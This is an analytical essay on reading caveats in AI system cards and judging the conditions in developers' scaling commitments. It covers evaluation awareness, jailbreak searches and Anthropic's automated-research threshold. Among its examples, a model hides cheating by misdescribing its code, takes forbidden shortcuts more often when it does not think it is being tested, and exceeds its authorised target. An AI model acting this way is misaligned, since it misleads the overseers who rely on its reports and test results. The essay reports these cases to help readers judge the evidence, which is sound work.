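> We will plant hidden flaws of four kinds, each in five copies of the model, and leave 20 copies unchanged. An outside team will choose the kinds of flaw, and a second team that does not know which kinds were chosen will examine every copy for a week. If the second team finds fewer than 15 of the 20 flawed copies, or misses all five copies with any one kind of flaw, we will stop citing clean test results as evidence that the model is not misaligned. We will publish the results for each kind of flaw whatever they are.

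If the second team found 15 flawed copies but missed all five that had one particular kind of flaw, the developer would have to stop citing its clean results. It could not dismiss that kind of flaw as unrealistic, because it had agreed beforehand to let the outside team choose the flaws.

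## Reading the caveats in a system card

A risk report sets out its reasoning as an argument, but a system card can run to more than 200 pages of test results, and readers have to decide how much a caveat in it should worry them. They can ask whether the caveat should raise or lower their estimate of the risk, and whether the developer's conclusion changed accordingly. If a caveat weakens the evidence but the developer stays just as confident, something else must support the conclusion, and the developer should say what it is.

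Six kinds of caveat are common:

| Caveat | What a reader should take from it | What would make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot rule out that the model can do this" | The ability is more likely than if tests had ruled it out | The developer's estimate of the probability |
| "We are treating the model as dangerous, as a precaution" | Stronger safeguards apply, but the model may or may not be dangerous | The same |
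| "This result is a lower bound" | The model can do at least this much | How much more a determined user could get from it |
| "We found no evidence of a problem" | Very little, unless the search was thorough | The share of real problems that the search would have found |
| "The model may have recognised the test" | Its behaviour in use may differ | How its behaviour changes when it thinks it is in a test |
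| "This test is no longer hard enough" | A high score no longer shows where the model's abilities end | The evidence that now supports the conclusion |

### When tests understate the model

OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model described the test results as a "lower bound", because better prompting or more training might bring out further abilities. How much this caveat matters depends on the conclusion drawn from the results. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Finding further abilities would not undermine that conclusion. But a lower bound cannot show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because that claim requires an upper bound on the model's abilities.

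Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Participants in a trial used it for demanding scientific tasks, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No participant's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for biology. But the teams also reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed partly to the software around the model, so they might have done better if that software had worked properly.

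In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". If Anthropic had said beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would trigger it, readers could see how close the model had come and judge whether better software might have raised the score to 6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, expressed its judgement about CB-2 "with some uncertainty", which could mean 60 per cent sure or 95 per cent sure.

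Sometimes a model does so well on a test that the test can no longer show the limits of its abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of the model with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on the model's mistakes, the trend across earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

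METR was right to name this other evidence, because readers can then judge it separately. For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This doesn't make METR's judgement wrong, but assessors have to rely more on the developer when outside tests become too easy.

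### Precautionary classifications

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that "clearly ruling out" the risks covered by its next level of safeguards was no longer possible, though it had been for earlier models. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway. Two months later, OpenAI reported a similar decision in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*: "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

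Decisions like these can be sound policy. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon, and safeguards would cost a few million dollars and inconvenience some biologists. The developer should add the safeguards now rather than wait a year for a better estimate. But adding them doesn't change the 20 per cent chance that the model has the ability. Another developer that was 90 per cent sure would make the same decision and might describe it in the same words.

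A precautionary classification also means the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to help someone cause harm, so it needs evidence that the safeguards work. It may still have to show that the model is below the next threshold, perhaps using the same tests that could not establish whether it was below the first.

The verb often shows whether a developer is stating a decision or making a claim about its models. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none of them "reach" the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Treating a model as High capability is a decision about safeguards, so no test result could make it false, whereas a test could contradict the claim that a model doesn't reach a threshold. By November OpenAI was making testable claims about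 cybersecurity and about biology and chemistry too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as having "determined" that both models "meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

Google DeepMind gave a more informative warning. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, which meant that revised versions might reach the actual threshold within a few months. This statement is still loose, but readers can check it against the next few models.

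### Searches that found nothing

Anthropic reported of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". A *jailbreak* is a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The sentence gives no sign of how thorough the search was. An invented version does:

> Four outside teams spent 600 hours looking for a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests. They found 11 that work on a few requests and none that works on most. In an earlier trial, the same teams found nine of the ten weaknesses we had planted.

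The number of attempts also matters. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in "0% of cases". The true rate for GPT-6 Astra could be as high as 10 per cent if OpenAI ran 30 trials, but is probably below 0.1 per cent if it ran 3,000.

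Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is true of every test of every model, so by itself it gives readers no reason to trust this result less than any other. More usefully, OpenAI also clarified in the same update which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how one test that tempts the model to misbehave related to the training. Readers need this information to tell whether the model had been trained on similar tasks.

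A search can also turn up a problem that the searchers then dismiss. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a researcher running Fable 5.2 on a benchmark for cheating. The model appeared not to cheat at all in most of the test environments. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest, so the researcher first thought the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its code. Someone who stopped at the first reading could have truthfully reported finding no good evidence of cheating in those runs.

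### Warnings that the model recognises tests

Developers now report evaluation awareness more openly, but readers cannot correct the other results just by knowing how often it occurs. Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2 using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model scored evaluation awareness at least 6 out of 10 in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

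cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the meaning of this figure is unclear. By Anthropic's definition, a score of 6 means that awareness of the test was connected to something the model chose to do. The model may therefore have recognised the test in many other transcripts without a visible effect. cheema also objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size.

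The direction matters because awareness can make test results look too good or too bad. If a model behaves better than usual because it thinks its developer is watching, readers should trust it less than its results suggest. They should trust it more if it behaves worse because it thinks it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt.

peralice tried to measure the effect by adding one line to the start of a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. If a developer tested Fable 5.2 only in conditions like those with the line, it would report about a fifth of the cheating that users would see in conditions like those without it.

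That correction should not be applied to Anthropic's own results. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. The experiment measured the effect in a single environment, using the change of wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work. But it shows that the missing number can be measured. A developer could run its whole audit with and without such a line and publish both sets of results.

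OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. His argument is reasonable if awareness improves the model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI could check whether it does with the same kind of experiment.

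### What a study of the GPT-5 card found

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues examined the whole GPT-5 system card more systematically. They wanted to know what standards OpenAI was implicitly holding the model to when it published the card in August 2025.

Two researchers, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, searched the 60-page card for claims. They counted any statement about what the model could or could not do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. A third, who specialised in safety-critical systems, helped them settle disagreements in about ten hours of meetings. They then worked backwards from each claim to the requirement it seemed meant to satisfy. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements, none of which OpenAI had written down as a requirement.

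Some of the requirements were too vague to test. One was that GPT-5 "shall be fair", but the card did not define fairness and supported the requirement only with scores on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. For another, about users who become emotionally dependent on the model, the card described research that OpenAI intended to do, so there was no result to check. The researchers also had to supply many definitions. Of the seven ambiguous terms in a published extract, the card defined three, including "deception", but it did not define "safeguard".

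Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for example by requiring it to deceive users less often. These are easier to test, but they don't limit how dangerous the model can be. A model that deceived users in 30 per cent of tests would pass if its predecessor had done so in 40 per cent.

The study also tried to trace each requirement to its evidence. The requirement about chemical and biological abilities had 29 supporting claims, while the requirements about fairness and multilingual support had one each. Seven claims supported the same eight requirements, so an error in one of those claims could affect all eight. Some requirements made sense only to someone who had also read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

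When the researchers drew the chemical and biological argument as a diagram, half the evidence was about safeguards. The chemistry case depended especially on safeguards, because it included only one assessment of the model's abilities. The researchers worded the capability requirement as GPT-5 having "little to no" chemical or biological capabilities. But OpenAI had classified the more powerful version of GPT-5 as High capability as a precaution, and had not claimed that it lacked those abilities. Three trained readers spent weeks on the card and still recorded a decision about safeguards as a standard for what the model could do.

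That mistake is one reason to treat the exact list of requirements with caution. Another is that the list includes a requirement that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities" within a defined scope, which is odd because OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger. The study covers one card, and the researchers did not interview the people who wrote it. The study's strongest findings are the ones anyone can confirm by reading the card, such as the missing definition of fairness.

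### What American courts require of a warning

Courts in the United States have spent three decades deciding when a caveat is specific enough to give a company legal protection. Companies publish profit forecasts, and investors who lose money when a forecast fails often sue. Congress wanted companies to keep publishing forecasts, so the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a *safe harbour* that protects them from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements.

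A company is protected if it identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make actual results materially different. It is also protected if investors cannot prove that it knew the statement was false.

In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), Baxter, a medical products company, had listed several risks to its business alongside its forecasts. A federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case at an early stage because it could not yet tell whether the list, though more than boilerplate, included the risks Baxter itself had considered most important when it made the forecasts. The warnings had also stayed the same while the risks may have changed. The court expected a company to disclose the main risks it knew about at the time, but not to predict exactly what would go wrong.

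*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) concerned a worse warning. In May 2001, after heavy losses on high-yield bonds, American Express told investors that it expected its losses for the rest of the year to be substantially lower. Two months later it announced a charge of $826 million. The company had warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". The court thought this was close to boilerplate, since it meant that the company would lose money on its bonds if the bonds did badly. A developer that promises its safeguards will prevent misuse "provided that they work as intended" gives the same kind of warning.

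Courts have also objected to companies that describe a past event as a future possibility. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. In 2023 an appeals court allowed the investors to pursue that claim. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Another appeals court had earlier been much more sceptical of such claims. Similarly, if a model has already broken out of a test environment, the developer should not write in the system card that it "could in principle" do so.

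A reader can apply two of these tests without legal training. The first is to compare a caveat with the same passage in the previous card. If the model has become much more capable and the wording has not changed, the caveat probably does not describe this model's risks. The second is to ask whether a competitor could print the caveat unchanged. "No test captures everything a model can do" fails this test, while Anthropic's remark about software problems in its biology trial passes.

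The analogy has limits, because securities law determines who has to pay, not whether a statement was true. American Express won its case even though its forecast failed and its warning was poor, because the investors had not shown that its managers knew the forecast was false. Several courts have also read the statute as protecting a company that gives meaningful warnings, even if it knew its forecast was false. The safe harbour applies only to statements about the future, whereas most claims in a system card are about what a model can do now. Claims about rare catastrophes may also never be proved right or wrong, unlike profit forecasts, which are settled within months.

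The law can even encourage the habit it is supposed to discourage. A company's lawyers have little reason to leave out a warning that costs almost nothing to add and might help in court. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, cited research showing that the risk sections of annual reports grew by more than 50 per cent between 2006 and 2014, while the other sections grew by about 10 per cent.

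In 2020 the SEC responded by discouraging companies from listing risks that could apply to any business. Companies that still list them must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". Any company whose risk section is longer than 15 pages must also summarise it in no more than two pages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the biology tests "used to assess" each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI also labels some tests as exploratory. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which the model has to predict the outcomes of biology experiments. The test uses only 21 unpublished results from seven academics. These labels help readers find the results that could have changed the classification. A developer could sort its caveats in the same way, putting those that affect a threshold decision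 beside that decision and those that apply to every model at the end.

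## Judging the conditions in scaling commitments

A system card describes a model that already exists, whereas a scaling commitment is a promise about models that the developer may not have built yet. Most of these promises have the same form: if a model reaches capability X, the developer will do Y, unless Z. This invented example specifies all three parts:

> If a model solves more than half the tasks in our published cyberattack test, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to get past its safeguards and failed. The only exception is for government agencies defending their own networks. We will announce each exception within a week.

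The developer breaks this promise only if X has happened, it releases the model without doing Y, and Z doesn't apply. If any one of the three is vague enough, nobody can show that the developer broke its promise. A less careful version has the same problem in every part:

> If we determine that a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, we will put appropriate safeguards in place before release, unless developments elsewhere make this unnecessary.

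A reader can judge such a promise by asking whether an outsider who knew all the facts could tell if the developer had broken it. The question assumes full knowledge because secrecy is a separate problem. If the first developer hid its test scores, outsiders could not check its promise unless the scores leaked. Even with all of the second developer's records, people would still disagree about what counts as "dangerous", "appropriate" and "unnecessary".

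### How each part becomes vague

Developers often make X depend on their own judgement. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company considers its threshold for automated research met "if we determine that" certain conditions hold. If a model met the conditions in March but the company did not determine this until June, nobody could say that it had broken its promise in April. Some judgement is unavoidable, since no single test measures how well a model does research. But a developer could limit its discretion by agreeing to treat the threshold as met whenever a named outside reviewer concludes that it is.

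Scaling commitments often promise a safeguard that nobody has designed yet. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards rather than specify them in advance. A developer can state how well a safeguard has to work even if it can't describe the best one for a model that is two years away. The study's ideal framework therefore pairs a measurable threshold for the danger with one for the protection. For example, a developer could promise that once a model can find flaws in banking software, its filters will stop at least 99 per cent of requests to do so in an outside test, and that the developer will pause if they don't. Its engineers could still choose how to build the filters.

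Anthropic also prefers to specify results rather than lists of controls, but the results it specifies are harder to check. It recommends that developers of dangerous models "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An outsider might find Anthropic's argument weak but could not show that the company had broken a promise.

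The most common forms of Z are phrases such as "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used discretionary language for significant actions such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who would make the final decision. An exception can be much more precise. In the first invented promise, for example, the developer has to announce each exception, so it can't claim after an incident that one had applied all along.

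Anthropic's policy includes both very precise and very vague promises:

| Promise in the July 2026 policy | Could an outsider with the facts say whether Anthropic had broken it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, from the publication dates |
| Share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees | Yes, from company records |
| Keep its filters against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its first ones | Mostly, by trying the same attacks on both |
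| At the automated research threshold, become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programmes combined | Partly. The policy sets no deadline |
| If it has a clear lead, delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Barely. People could disagree about both the lead and the argument |
| "Strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances | No. An hour's discussion might be enough |

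Promises to publish and share documents are the easiest to check, and promises to stop work on a dangerous model are the hardest. A reader who counted only the checkable promises would overestimate how much the policy restricts what Anthropic can build.

### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, published their study in December 2025. It covers twelve companies' frameworks, which followed a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

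Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Each commitment behind that score already appears in at least one company's framework, which weakens the excuse that nobody could yet write a better one.

Copying the best existing commitments would help companies more on some subjects than on others. On governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, it would raise a company with the median score from 20 to 75 per cent. On analysing and evaluating risk, it would raise the score only from 17 to 39 per cent. One explanation the researchers suggest is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still under development.

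All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They thought the frameworks might be more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account. The vagueness matters more now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework.

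The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, though readers can check their reasoning. They scored whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a company that ignores its promises could outscore a more careful one that wrote less down. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped write the standard they used. Some of the documents are now out of date, because Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study and Google DeepMind issued a new edition of its framework in April 2026.

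### Promises that depend on rivals

Several of the twelve companies measured their risk relative to their competitors' risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. If three developers each promise to be no more dangerous than the others, one careless release allows all three to relax their standards without breaking their promises.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main promise was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place.

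The rewrite of 24 February removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

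The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its automated research threshold) and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match their precautions.

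Neither commitment applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the policy leaves the company free to choose its response in the case it was most worried about. Anthropic could still pause, and it states in the policy that it would strongly consider doing so.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their commitments depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety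 Framework was much looser. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Uncertainty about what rivals are doing leaves OpenAI's obligation in force, but may mean that Anthropic's never begins. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that its exception applies. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that one of its two situations applies, and it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. OpenAI also has to announce when it uses its exception, so outsiders can see that it has.

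If Anthropic judges that the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar dangers, it must describe those competitors in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. These rules don't limit how much risk Anthropic can take, but they make it harder to use the exception quietly.

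### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how a condition can change as models approach it. The company introduced the threshold in October 2024 and has changed its definition four times since.

| Date | Definition or change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI that can dramatically speed up progress |
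| February 2026 | The test for a dramatic speed-up becomes AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | AI's contribution doesn't count as a dramatic speed-up if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing |

A company can now meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three generations of models without such help. For the second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster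 progress.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, so at double the pace they would improve about 81-fold (9 × 9).

The April change settled an ambiguity. In its notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken the February wording to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. The difference is large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but on the productivity reading they would suggest that Anthropic was far past the threshold. Its models were not improving 12 times as fast, partly because a researcher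 who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run.

The July change excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose researchers run out of easy ideas, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, but AI tools restore it. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, yet capabilities improve no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count because the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

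Both changes are reasonable, since a developer whose models improve at the usual pace has more time to deal with the risks. But both ruled out an interpretation under which Anthropic would have reached the threshold sooner. The July wording took effect a week before 15 July, the date the August risk report covers, when the company's own figures were close to the limit.

In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

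METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

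METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team thought progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had been crossed.

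A threshold of exactly two can't settle a decision when the plausible values run from 1.1 to 2.9. The policy doesn't specify which capabilities index to use or what should happen if the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold. It does require a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, but Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, and using that as the baseline could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. If Anthropic had promised to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the plausible range included two, an outsider could have used METR's results to check whether it had kept that promise.

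### Expected and observed progress

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A week earlier, it had written that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. This is compatible with the announcement, which was about the company's expected progress rather than a single model.

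There is good reason to let expectations count, because a threshold that required observed progress could be met too late. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the developer has already done the research behind it and may be using the resulting models to build their successors. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, the company added that this had already happened.

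But an outsider can't check an expectation without seeing the forecast behind it. To avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. If progress slowed in 2027, Anthropic could reply that its expectation had been reasonable in November. Before 10 November, nobody outside the company could have shown that Anthropic already expected a doubling and hadn't said so.

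Anthropic could make its determination checkable without publishing anything useful to competitors. It could give METR a dated forecast, such as how far its benchmark index would rise by May 2027. METR could then announce whether the forecast came true.

The November determination itself doesn't seem like an escape, because Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold when it could have waited for more data. But the consequences were milder than a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. These include ambitious security research and keeping central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems then search for threats. Both projects are demanding, but Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals and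 "not hard commitments".

Anthropic also changes the conditions it judges. In July, it recorded that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated computer networks were feasible within the next one to two years, although it still planned to finish the first phase of that work. This conclusion may be right, but a developer with this freedom can avoid breaking its promise by revising either the threshold or the work that follows from it.

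The determination also left unclear whether two of Anthropic's commitments now apply. Anthropic must obtain an external review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. Its commitment to delay when it has a clear lead also depends on having such a model or being about to have one. The policy defines "highly capable" by whether a model crosses the threshold, but in November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold through its expected rate of progress, without naming a model. Anthropic could argue that neither commitment applies yet, while a critic could argue that both do if the expected models are imminent, and the policy's wording doesn't settle the disagreement.

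### Justified revision and escape

Mowshowitz takes these policies seriously but no longer literally. In his review of the August risk report, he predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected developers to act if a model had not technically crossed a threshold but was obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to capture. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed like good decisions about which models to release.

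He objects that a promise to use good judgement is different from a promise to do Y if X happens. The if-then form was meant to settle the response before anyone was under pressure to release a model, because people in a hurry find reasons why a rule shouldn't apply. He thinks developers should sometimes honour a threshold even when they believe it is mistaken, and accept real disadvantages for doing so. He doesn't want the rules to be permanent, because developers wouldn't write strict rules if they could never loosen them.

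The best argument for flexibility comes from Anthropic's own record. Its first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. A year later, the company concluded that these abilities did not require those safeguards at the levels it had originally considered. It had also promised to test its models every three months, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said that the extra days had produced better tests, and that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It changed the interval to six months, which it could not have done under a rigid commitment.

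The late tests also show why a precise promise is useful. Anthropic could tell that it had missed the deadline, and it had to explain why. If it had promised to test its models "regularly", it would have had nothing to disclose, and readers would not have learned about the problem with the schedule.

Critics are more troubled by the removal of the unilateral commitment. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". They argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on what other companies did, it could have said so from the start.

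Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They want companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because otherwise outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker promise. Anthropic already does this, and publishes marked-up comparisons for many of its versions. But a log's usefulness depends on how well it explains the changes. On its web page, the company described the April change to the research threshold as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's own log it acknowledged "some substantive changes". Readers therefore still need to compare the old and new wording themselves.

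A justified revision gives a reason to think that the old threshold was a poor measure of danger. The developer should be able to defend that reason without mentioning the cost of compliance or an approaching release. An escape changes the rule because the developer is about to break it. Both can come with the same explanation, so it is safer to limit when a looser rule can take effect. An invented clause might read:

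> We may change this threshold at any time. If we loosen it, the new wording will apply only to models whose training begins at least six months after the change. Until then we will follow the old wording, even if we think it is mistaken. We will publish what the old wording would have required for each of our current models.

A developer with this rule could still correct its mistakes, but not in time to benefit from the correction in the release that prompted it. The developer could also tighten a threshold immediately.

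A change from May 2025 shows what the rule would add. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. In the same month it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal a model. These reasons concern danger and may well be correct, but because of the timing, readers can't tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was wrong or because Opus 4 would not have met it. Under the invented clause, Anthropic would have had to disclose whether Opus 4 met the original standard.

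The February 2026 rewrite is harder to defend as a correction. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, which suggests that it was not trying to avoid that work.

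But Anthropic removed the unilateral commitment because pausing alone might do more harm than good, not because the old policy had misjudged the danger. The argument against pausing alone was already available when Anthropic first made the promise in 2023. Anthropic explained the change openly and may be right that the new policy is better for the world. It is still a different promise, and a customer or employee who chose the company because of the old one has reason to reconsider.

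## Acting when an assumption fails

An assumption constrains a developer only if the developer has to act differently when it fails. A developer could word an assumption precisely, test it every week, see it fail and carry on as before. Developers therefore have to decide beforehand how they will respond, because the people who discover the failure may have a release to finish and good reasons to call the failure minor.

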